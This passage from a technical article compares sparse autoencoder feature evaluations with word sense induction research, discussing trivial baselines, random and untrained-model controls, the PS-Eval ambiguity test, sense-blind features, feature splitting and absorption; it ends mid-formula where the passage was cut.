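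In 2010, the mapping still compressed the scores into a narrow range, with most systems and some of the random ones scoring between 56% and 62%. The mapped answers used only about 1.5 senses per word, however many groups a system had found.

### What later systems changed

Two later systems, PolyLM and LSDP, have beaten the baselines that outscored every system in 2010. PolyLM learns several vectors for each word while it learns to predict missing words. LSDP uses BERT to generate words that could replace the target word, then clusters them. Mosolova and colleagues ran both, along with GPT-4o and other language models, on the 2010 data and on their more natural sample from SemCor.

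| | 2010: V-measure | 2010: paired F-score | 2010: B-cubed | SemCor sample: B-cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLM (large) | 43.6 | 67.5 | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| LSDP | 38.9 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.3 | 63.9 | 47.7 | 66.9 |
| One group for all uses | 0 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| A group for each use | 31.7 | 0 | 8.0 | 24.1 |

In the first two columns, PolyLM and LSDP beat both trivial answers. But under B-cubed, the one-cluster baseline wins by more than 11 points on the same 2010 data. Mosolova and colleagues suggest that tuning systems for the competition's own scores made them worse on other scores. That may explain part of the drop, but it is surprisingly large for two scores that often give similar values.

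The SemCor result is easier to explain, because the one-cluster baseline gets a perfect score on the sample's many single-sense words. The baseline did worst on verbs, which average about 2.4 senses. It scored 65.7 there, while a version of BERT trained further on Wiktionary scored 67.8. On adjectives, which average about 1.7 senses, the baseline scored 80.0 and the best clustering of BERT-type vectors scored 77.0.

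These figures come from the data that Mosolova and colleagues used to choose their settings. On separate test data, the baseline scored 74.4, their best unsupervised method 74.0 and PolyLM 72.7. Only a method that used Wiktionary did better, with 76.0, and WSI is supposed to work without that kind of resource. The method used the dictionary to train the vectors further, to supply example sentences that had to be put in the same group if they shared a sense, and to set the number of groups.

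The difference between 74.4 and 74.0 is small, and Mosolova and colleagues don't report a significance test, so it's safer to conclude that unsupervised methods have shown no advantage over the trivial baseline than that they are worse. PolyLM did beat the baseline on the SemCor sample, by 33.6 to 28.1 on normalised mutual information, but the version of the measure they used doesn't penalise splitting a sense into pure groups.

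The results for language models are also dated. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received all the sentences for a word in one prompt and had to give each a sense number. The Llama models in the same test tended to lose track after about 300 sentences. Current models handle long tasks much better, so these scores don't show how well a language model can do today.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

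For features, there are two things an evaluator can randomise, the model and the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues randomised the model. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
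- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in a text. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

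The control helps to explain the overlap. A model with random weights still receives the same input vector every time the word "small" appears, so it produces related activations from which an SAE can learn a feature for the word. One of the randomised models had this feature. The language model described it as covering adjectives of size or things described by their size, which is vague but good enough to predict when "small" is highlighted. In the control, "small" has no consistent vector, so the SAE can't learn a feature for it.

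Heap and colleagues then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features from the trained model were spread over many tokens but still easy to explain. In the randomised models, features spread over more tokens tended to be harder to explain.

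So the trained models did contain something extra, but the average explanation score didn't show it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested only one family of language models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that the results differ because language is already made up of sparse, meaningful units, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be.

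### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The close results they report come from three baseline designs. The first fixes every feature's direction at random and trains only the part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active. The second fixes the weights that determine when each feature is active, but learns the thresholds and directions. The third learns the directions but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

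The table gives their results for one type of SAE at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction. The probe predicts a concept from a single feature. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| | Explained variance | Probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
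| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The scales also make the differences look smaller than they are, because a useless SAE doesn't score zero. Guessing gives 0.50 on the probe. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should also get about 0.50. In the tests on Llama 3 8B, one random SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 and still scored 0.485 on editing.

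If we measure from 0.50 instead of zero, the SAE with fixed random directions keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage on the probe but only about 25% on editing. The probe result is more worrying for anyone matching features to concepts, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept, even if their directions are random.

The least random design has the strongest editing result. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a negligible chance that any of the random starting points lies within the permitted distance of a given true direction. They conclude that the SAE can't have found the true directions. But its features can still move towards them. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so a feature that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with the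 concept. Training can also freely change when the feature is active. The SAE's success on editing shows that editing doesn't require precise directions, which is weaker than showing that random features are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests support the same conclusion. Over two models, three layers in total and three training runs for each design, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on the probe and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helps, but much less than people would expect if the scores measured the discovery of real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs.

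Some of the gaps are also too small to measure reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He calculated that two single runs of the one-feature probe must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.016 for explanation scores. By that standard, the 0.03 gap between the best random baseline and the trained SAE could be noise for the probe, but probably not for explanations. These thresholds account for noise in the test but not for the additional noise from retraining the SAE.

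Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains, using earlier versions of the SAE as a baseline. Two of the tests failed this check. Both switch off selected features to see whether this removes one concept without damaging others, and with 500 features switched off, their scores fell during training. One of them also misranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built for artificial data whose true features he knew, placing it below 11 of 35 trained ones.

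### The word itself as a feature

Many features in the randomised models did little more than detect a word, which suggests a baseline that doesn't need an SAE. For each concept, the evaluator finds the word that best predicts it and scores that word as if it were a feature. If a feature labelled "legal language" does no better than the word "court", the evaluator has no evidence that the feature represents anything broader.

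There is a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour such words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied an idealised model in which text that contains reasoning always includes a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along with content that varies from one example to the next. The activation is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and g is a random vector, with an average squared length of 1, spread over many other directions. An SAE that penalises the sum of its activations pays separately for each direction it uses. When the directions are at right angles to each other, the best solution shrinks every component by λ/2, where λ is the size of the penalty, and sets anything smaller to zero.

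For example, suppose a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.6, which makes the cutoff 0.3. The cue has a strength of 1, so it survives at 0.7. The varying content has about the same total length, but only about 0.1 of it lies in any one direction, so roughly 99.7% of its components disappear. The SAE keeps "wait" and loses most of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another. A real SAE can learn directions that suit its data better, so the calculation shows only that the penalty pushes towards simple cues.

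Ma and colleagues tested for this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, the criterion earlier researchers had used to identify "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which makes it easier for a feature to count as word-driven. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on labelling a feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning text.

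A match with a single word isn't always a failure, as the "Ajax" feature showed. The baseline matters when the label implies more than a match with that word can justify.

### A supervised probe as the ceiling

Baselines show what a trivial method would score, but not how much higher a better method could score. To estimate that, the evaluator needs a method trained on the human labels. The organisers of the 2007 WSI competition made this comparison in their exchange with Pedersen. The most-frequent-sense baseline scored 78.7%, the best induced senses scored 81.6% after mapping, and the best supervised system scored 88.7%. The induced senses therefore covered only 29% of the distance between the baseline and the supervised system.

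Pedersen objected that the comparison was unfair because the induction programs had clustered the test sentences along with the rest. The organisers answered that supervised systems could also use unlabelled test sentences. To avoid this dispute, evaluators of SAEs should give the SAE and the probe access to the same data from the start.

For features, the usual ceiling is a probe that uses the model's full activations. Chanin recounts that Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when labels were scarce or unreliable. Klotz and colleagues found a similar gap for images. An alternative ceiling is an SAE trained with labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* compares ordinary SAEs with ones trained to give known concepts their own features, such as "actor" being the subject of a sentence.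 The ordinary SAEs matched the concepts less well, as expected.

The ceiling also helps locate the cause of a failure. If the probe succeeds and the features fail, the information is in the model but the SAE has not isolated it. If the probe fails too, the features' low score is not evidence against the SAE, because the model may not represent the concept in a form the probe can read, or the labels may be too unreliable to learn from.

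### A practical set of baselines

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good score, so one can't replace another.

| Comparison | How to build it | If the features do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Fix the SAE's directions or activation weights at random and train the rest | The match may come from having many features to choose from |
| Untrained model | Train the same SAE on a model with randomised weights | The match may reflect the input, not what the model learned |
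| The raw word | Use the single word that best predicts the concept | The label may claim more than the feature detects |
| Supervised probe | Train a classifier on the model's full activations | Not a failure: the features match the ceiling |

Every baseline should get the same advantages as the real features. If the evaluator searches over five thresholds and combines up to three features for each concept, the random features should get the same search. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training random baselines on the same data and settings as the SAE, repeating the runs with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. An average over measures could hide a result like theirs, in which random directions did well on the probe and badly on editing.

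For common concepts, the evaluator should also report the score of a feature that is always active. If a concept is present in a proportion p of inputs, this feature has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.02 for a concept present in 1% of inputs and 0.57 for one present in 40%.

These baselines can also coincide. If every test sentence contains the word "space" and the task is to separate its meanings, a feature for the raw word is active on every sentence. This makes it identical to the always-active feature and to the one-cluster baseline, which no system beat on paired F-score in 2010.

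## A test that uses ambiguous words to score features

PS-Eval, a test by Minegishi and colleagues, measures whether an SAE separates the meanings of an ambiguous word like "space". It takes two sentences that contain the word and checks whether the feature most active on it changes when the meaning changes. This is the most direct use so far of word-sense data to score features, but it shares an old problem with WSI evaluations in that a useless SAE can get a respectable score.

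### Sentence pairs from dictionaries

The sentences come from the Word-in-Context dataset (*WiC*; Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018). Each item has two sentences that share a noun or verb, and a label for whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "bed" is labelled "different" when one sentence is about the bed of a river and the other is about a bed somebody sleeps in. "Window" is labelled "same" for a window of time for catching thieves and a window of good weather for working on the lawn.

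Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados collected example sentences from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of English verbs, and labelled two examples as having the same meaning if the source listed them under one sense. WordNet has more than 40 senses for the verb "run", so in many of the pairs labelled "different", the two meanings were nearly impossible to tell apart. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose two senses were close neighbours in WordNet or shared one of its 44 broad categories. People who judged samples without a dictionary were right on 57% of the removed pairs and 80% of the kept pairs.

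The removal affected only pairs with two listed senses, so the remaining "different" pairs are mostly clear, but a "same" pair can still cover quite different uses. In one of Minegishi and colleagues' examples, an open space in a jungle and the space between somebody's teeth count as one meaning. A lexicographer can reasonably file both under "empty area", but separating them could help a language model predict the next word, since different words are likely to follow. An SAE with one feature for clearings and another for small gaps would be marked wrong on this pair, and a yes-or-no label doesn't allow for a partial match.

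### Comparing the strongest features

Minegishi and colleagues kept the pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters. They used 1,112 pairs, half labelled "same" and half "different". They put each sentence into a fixed template that also names the target word, passed the model's activation vector for that word through the SAE, and recorded which feature was strongest. Each pair then fell into one of four cells.

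| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest feature | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the proportion of same-meaning pairs that share a strongest feature. Specificity is the proportion of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest features. Precision is the proportion of pairs with a shared strongest feature that also share a meaning.

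This test closely resembles the older WSI evaluations. It assigns each sentence to its strongest feature, which is the rule from the 2007 competition, and its F1 score for pairs is the paired F-score, calculated on a sample in which exactly half the pairs share a sense. The obvious baseline is therefore an SAE with the same strongest feature for every sentence, which is the same as the one-cluster baseline.

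The table shows results for three publicly available SAEs and two trivial answers. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from the definitions and the published scores.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Always the same feature | Always different features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | – |
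| Recall | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Recall + specificity − 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

An SAE whose strongest feature is always the same gets every same-meaning pair right and every different-meaning pair wrong. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. Two of the three real SAEs have a lower F1.

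Minegishi and colleagues considered the opposite extreme, an SAE whose features activate at random. Two sentences almost never share a strongest feature in such an SAE, so its specificity is close to 1. They therefore warn against relying on specificity alone and recommend accuracy or F1 as safer. Accuracy is safe here, but F1 has the opposite weakness, because it rewards an SAE for never changing its strongest feature.

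In the bottom row, both trivial answers score 0 and a perfect SAE scores 1. With equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, this score is twice the accuracy minus one, apart from rounding. Guessing on 1,112 pairs would typically give an accuracy within 0.015 of 0.50, so the results for Pythia and Gemma are hard to distinguish from guessing. The GPT-2 result is well above chance, about halfway between guessing and the 80% that people achieved on WiC.

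The GPT-2 scores mean that the strongest feature stayed the same in about 523 of the 556 same-meaning pairs and about 345 of the 556 different-meaning pairs. It changed in the other 244 pairs, of which about 211, or 86%, had different meanings. A change of strongest feature is therefore good evidence that the meaning changed, but an unchanged feature is weak evidence that the meaning is the same.

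The comparison between models is less informative because the SAEs differ in size, training and layer (layer 4 for GPT-2 and Pythia, layer 20 for Gemma). Minegishi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to tune SAEs separately for each model. That may be right, but the low scores could equally come from the test's use of a single feature.

### Size, activation function and layer

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, by default on the WiC sentences themselves. Larger SAEs were generally more accurate.

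| Number of features | Accuracy at layer 4 | Accuracy at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.601 | 0.498 |
| 12,288 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 24,576 | 0.659 | 0.637 |
| 49,152 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| 98,304 | 0.658 | 0.669 |

They suggest that an optimal size exists, since accuracy at layer 4 levels off at about 49,000 features. But the final drop at layer 4 is only about ten pairs, and accuracy at layer 6 is still rising. The results are better evidence that increasing the size helps, with diminishing returns, than that there is an optimum.

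Minegishi and colleagues also compared activation functions, the rules that determine which features are active. Researchers introduced JumpReLU and TopK to get more accurate reconstructions from fewer active features. But the older ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily produce features with clearer meanings.

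Comparing against the baseline changes part of this ranking. One of the JumpReLU SAEs at layer 4 had a recall of 0.995, a precision of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.667, so it scored almost the same as an SAE whose strongest feature is the same for every input. A TopK SAE with 384 active features had a slightly lower F1 of 0.655, with a recall of 0.620 and a precision of 0.694, which imply a specificity of about 0.73. Recall plus specificity minus one is therefore about 0 for the JumpReLU SAE and about 0.35 for the TopK SAE.

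It isn't clear whether ReLU beats TopK. The F1 and recall reported for ReLU imply a corrected score of 0.44, but the accuracy of 0.659 reported for what seem to be the same settings implies 0.32. All these SAEs were also far less sparse than most. The ReLU version averaged 531 active features per token, compared with about 32 for Klotz and colleagues' SAEs, so the ranking may not apply to sparser SAEs.

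Specificity rose from about the sixth layer onward, and it was much higher for an SAE trained on the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words. From this, Minegishi and colleagues infer that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings. This is plausible, since the rest of the sentence can only influence the model's representation of a word through attention. But specificity also rises if the strongest feature changes more often for reasons unrelated to meaning. The attention SAE had a lower F1 than the others. Between layers 4 and 6, recall for the ReLU SAE fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and accuracy was lower at layer 6 than at layer 4 for four of the five sizes in the table.

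The models' own vectors suggest a more complicated pattern, in which the distance between a word's meanings rises and then falls across the layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences that give it different meanings. In GPT-2 small, the average distance for unrelated meanings was 0.07 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.17 in late layers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern.

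The late layers still carried the distinction, however. When Scott and colleagues copied a word's late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the first sentence. A test that looks for large differences in activations may therefore underrate late layers. This could have lowered the score of the Gemma SAE, which came from layer 20 of 26, although Scott and colleagues did not test Gemma or SAEs.

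Their study also shows why PS-Eval's same-meaning pairs are useful. To check that the distances reflected meaning, Scott and colleagues compared them with distances for a word in reordered sentences, such as one where the cat chases the mouse and one where the mouse chases the cat. In Llama, the middle-layer distance was 0.55 for ambiguous words and 0.22 for reordered sentences. But reordered sentences contain the same words, so a fairer comparison would be two unrelated sentences that use a word in the same sense. These would show how much of the distance comes from context alone.

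### What the strongest feature responds to

PS-Eval assumes that the strongest feature on a word is about the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and one of their examples illustrates the problem. They applied the logit lens, which estimates which next tokens a feature makes more likely, to the strongest feature for several words. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" in a sentence about the gap between somebody's teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

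For "ball" meaning a formal dance, the top token was "oons", and "oon" was third. These look like endings for "balloons" and "balloon", so the feature may have more to do with spelling than with dancing. In a sentence about a ball rolling into a pocket, the strongest feature promoted "handler" and "player". PS-Eval counts the pair as a success because the two features are different, even though the first doesn't seem to represent the dance meaning.

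Other features could affect the score in either direction. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in the same family of Gemma SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues tested. Some tracked a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text, and others were related to part of speech. Sun and colleagues don't report how often these features are the strongest on a token, but PS-Eval might be comparing features like these.

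A feature for nouns would tend to push the test toward "same", because the target word is a noun in both sentences or a verb in both. A feature for position could push it toward "different", because the sentences vary in length. Sun and colleagues also found features that seem to follow the current topic, whatever it is. One pair of features at layer 12 switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. If features like these were the strongest on "bank", which one was strongest would depend on the surrounding discussion and might change even if every use of "bank" were financial.

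Looking at only one feature is also a poor way to detect information that several features carry together. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that SAE activations contain clear information about parts of speech, but that a compact group of features represents each category, rather than a single feature, and related categories share some features. If word senses work similarly, an SAE could represent both meanings of "bank" well while the strongest feature stays the same. The low scores for Pythia and Gemma therefore show only that their strongest features hardly separate the meanings in this test, and the SAEs may still represent both.

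Minegishi and colleagues suggest using more of the features in future versions of the test. They had already compared the full lists of feature activations for different-meaning pairs and found larger cosine distances between these lists than between the model's own vectors. But sparse lists often have few active entries in common, whatever the sentences mean. The comparison should also include same-meaning pairs, to show that the distance grows when the meaning changes.

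### Adding synonyms to the test

Every pair in PS-Eval contains the same word twice, so the test can't show whether a feature represents a meaning that other words share. A feature for the financial sense of "bank" might also be active on "lender", or it might respond only to certain sentences containing "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, vary both the word and the meaning, which gives four kinds of sentence pair:

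- the same word with the same meaning
- the same word with different meanings
- different words with the same meaning
- different words with different meanings.

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor and compared the activity of neurons in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, one word used with two meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms did. To measure the effect, they subtracted the similarity for synonyms from the similarity for one word with two meanings, then divided by the difference between the first and last kinds of pair in the list. A positive result means the word has more influence than the meaning. In GPT-2 small, the result was 0.74 at the first layer and 0.29 at the last, which fits the idea that deeper layers represent meaning more, though the word still has more influence even at the last layer.

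Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at SAE features that were active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of a word's two senses. They called a feature sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations on them differed by less than half a standard deviation. In GPT-2 small, between 18% and 33% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the SAE. In Pythia 410M, the range was 19% to 36%. An SAE with four times as many features did about as badly. At layer 8, for example, the smaller SAE averaged 2.7 sense-blind features per word and the larger one averaged 2.6.

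These percentages are rough. The words averaged about ten sentences per sense, so the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, almost as large as the cutoff. The results don't necessarily conflict with Minegishi and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs do better. A larger SAE's strongest feature for each sense could be better even if the same proportion of its features respond to both senses.

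Ait Hou and Hwa interpret sense-blind features as representing the form of a word, but this doesn't fit their main example. One feature in a GPT-2 SAE responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature this general can't identify any particular word. It is probably more like the frequently active features that Sun and colleagues found, such as those for position or grammar. A feature can therefore be sense-blind because it represents the word's form or because it has little to do with the word.

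Their practical advice is still good. If a feature's strongest examples all contain the same word, the evaluator should test whether the feature distinguishes that word's senses. Adding synonyms would then show whether the feature also responds to the same meaning in other words.

### Other ways to test for separate meanings

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier evaluations, including PS-Eval, for focusing on whether units are active. It instead compares the distributions of a unit's activation strengths on different concepts. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.34 for the model's own neurons, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with about 65,000.

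Rare features may account for some of this improvement. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept, and a feature that fires only once in the test data meets this condition automatically. The concepts they used were parts of speech, types of name, topics and emotions, so the results don't show how well the SAEs separate the senses of a word.

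A different training method might help where a larger SAE doesn't. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an ordinary SAE feature that covers "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", and another that covers cookies in recipes and on websites. SAEs trained with a penalty designed to make features less decomposable had separate features for these meanings. The examples are promising, but they don't show how often the method works. PS-Eval couldn't test the "too" example, because WiC contains only nouns and verbs.

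An evaluator may be able to avoid dictionary senses altogether. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects uses of a word from Wikipedia articles in different fields, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography. The software then measures how well a model's vectors separate the fields. This provides far more examples than a dictionary does, but it makes topic and meaning even harder to tell apart. To adapt the method for features, an evaluator would also need articles from different fields that use the word in the same sense.

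## When features are finer or coarser than human concepts

The dictionary labels in PS-Eval put a clearing in a jungle and a gap between teeth under one meaning of "space", but another dictionary might list them separately. Lexicographers sometimes describe each other as splitters, who give every difference in use its own sense, or lumpers, who prefer a few broad senses. WordNet tends to split. Its four most frequent senses of "law" include the rules that an authority imposes and a document that sets out rules for a particular activity, and either would fit "Parliament changed the law".

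SAEs also split some of the concepts on evaluators' lists into several features and combine others into one. Linguists dealt with this kind of mismatch mainly by changing the reference senses they scored against.

### Merging senses until annotators agree

*OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that used annotators' agreement to decide how fine the senses should be. For each word, a linguist arranges the WordNet senses in a tree, with broad distinctions near the root and individual senses at the tips, and picks branches to serve as groups. Two people then label 50 sentences with these groups. If they agree on fewer than 90%, the linguist revises the groups and tries again.

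The published part of the entry for "drive" puts 18 of WordNet's 22 senses into four groups. One group combines seven senses about operating or travelling in a vehicle, including driving a truck, driving to school and driving a taxi. Another covers hitting something, such as a golf ball, so that it moves fast.

Merging senses into groups made annotators at least three times as productive. A program trained on the new labels reached 86.3% accuracy on verbs, about 10% higher than its predecessor's accuracy on the original senses. Some of that gain comes from having fewer options to choose from, since a random guess is right 25% of the time with four groups and less than 6% of the time with 18 senses.

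Merging senses also makes the one-cluster baseline harder to beat. Suppose a word has 100 uses, divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four senses. Putting all the uses in one group gets a paired F-score of 0.45. If the linguist merges the two largest senses, the same single group gets 0.70. The 2010 WSI competition used OntoNotes senses as its answer key, which helps explain why no system beat this baseline on paired F-score.

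Grouping senses also removes some useful distinctions. OntoNotes puts "drive a nail" in the same group as "he drives me mad", because both involve forcing something into a position or state. A French translator needs a different verb for each (*enfoncer* and *rendre*), but both uses have the same label. A program that correctly separated them would get a lower score for splitting the group.

Agreement alone can't determine how finely to divide a word's senses, because annotators would agree perfectly if every word had only one sense. The OntoNotes procedure avoids this extreme by starting from fine senses and accepting groups once annotators agree on 90% of a 50-sentence sample. But the sample is so small that two annotators who would agree on 85% of sentences in the long run would still reach 90% about one time in five.

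### Do programs confuse similar senses?

If people struggle with fine distinctions, programs probably do too. Jurgens and Stevens (2011) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Sense Similarity on Word Sense Induction*. They replaced two equally common nouns with one made-up word throughout a large sample of Wikipedia, then checked whether a program could tell from the context which noun had been there.

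The method let Jurgens and Stevens control how similar the two meanings were. "Festival" and "offices" occur in different contexts, with a similarity of 0.14, while "festival" and "concerts" have a similarity of 0.48. They made 5,000 pairs from 98 base nouns and ran 20 programs, which combined four clustering algorithms with five ways of describing the context. Most of the programs became noticeably less accurate as soon as the similarity rose above zero. One algorithm, spectral clustering, did well on unrelated nouns but much worse on nouns that were even slightly similar.

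They then looked at errors on real words from the 2010 competition. They labeled each induced group with its most common OntoNotes sense and counted every use with a different sense as an error. For most programs, the wrong sense was more similar to the right one than a randomly chosen wrong sense would be.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented words, because the one-cluster baseline shows the same pattern, with a p-value below 10⁻²². That baseline never separates any senses, so its pattern can't come from similar senses being harder to separate than distant ones. A more likely explanation is that most large groups are labeled with the word's most frequent sense, which tends to be close to the other senses. The invented words avoid this problem because both nouns are equally common.

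Jurgens and Stevens also found that programs with more groups showed less bias towards similar senses, and suggested using such programs for words whose senses overlap. But the least biased program made 54.9 groups per word from about 89 uses. Most of its groups must have contained one or two uses, so naming each group after its most common sense leaves few errors in which a bias could appear.

The experiment with invented words suggests that an SAE's average score depends on how many pairs of similar concepts the concept list contains. An SAE that separates birds from ships may not separate yellow throats from yellow crowns. Klotz and colleagues got better results on everyday objects than on bird attributes, which fits this pattern. An evaluator could group pairs of concepts by similarity and report separately for each group how well the SAE tells the paired concepts apart.

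### Splitting as autoencoders grow

In WSI, the program often determines the number of groups. With an SAE, the researcher sets the number of features before training, and a concept that has one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a small SAE and three in a larger one. Of the three, one responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

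Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a concept whose correct label is rarely disputed, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on the model. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and asked for its first letter. They recorded the model's activations on the new word, trained a probe to identify the letter from those activations, and tested the probe on the 20% of words they had held back.

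To detect splitting, they trained sparse probes, each limited to a fixed number of SAE features, from 1 to 15. If an extra feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L in one SAE, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later feature added less than 0.01. One of the first two features responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other to words starting with a capital "L". For N, no extra feature raised F1 much.

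This kind of splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, where fewer features are active at once. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it much of a problem, because both halves are easy to find and some tasks need the finer distinction.

### Absorption

The more serious problem they found is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead. An SAE at layer 3 has a feature for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fires instead.

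The "short" feature also encodes that the word starts with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the general feature is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less confident that "short" starts with S. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe.

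F1 falls only slightly when a feature misses a small subtype of a concept. Suppose a concept has 100 cases, and a general feature fires on 90 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9, so its F1 is 2 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.947. The score is the same whether the ten missed cases are scattered at random or form a complete subtype. A deception alarm with this score might miss a random tenth of cases or every case of financial fraud.

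The sparsity penalty causes absorption by making it cheaper to represent a specific case with one feature than with two. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, a general property p is present in 25% of inputs. A specific property c is present in 5%, and only when p is present too. The two properties have directions at right angles to each other. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both properties are present, the general feature has strength 1 − δ and the specific feature has strength 1, with c + δp as its direction. The reconstruction is

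(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is perfect for every value of δ. But the average total activation, which the SAE pays for, is

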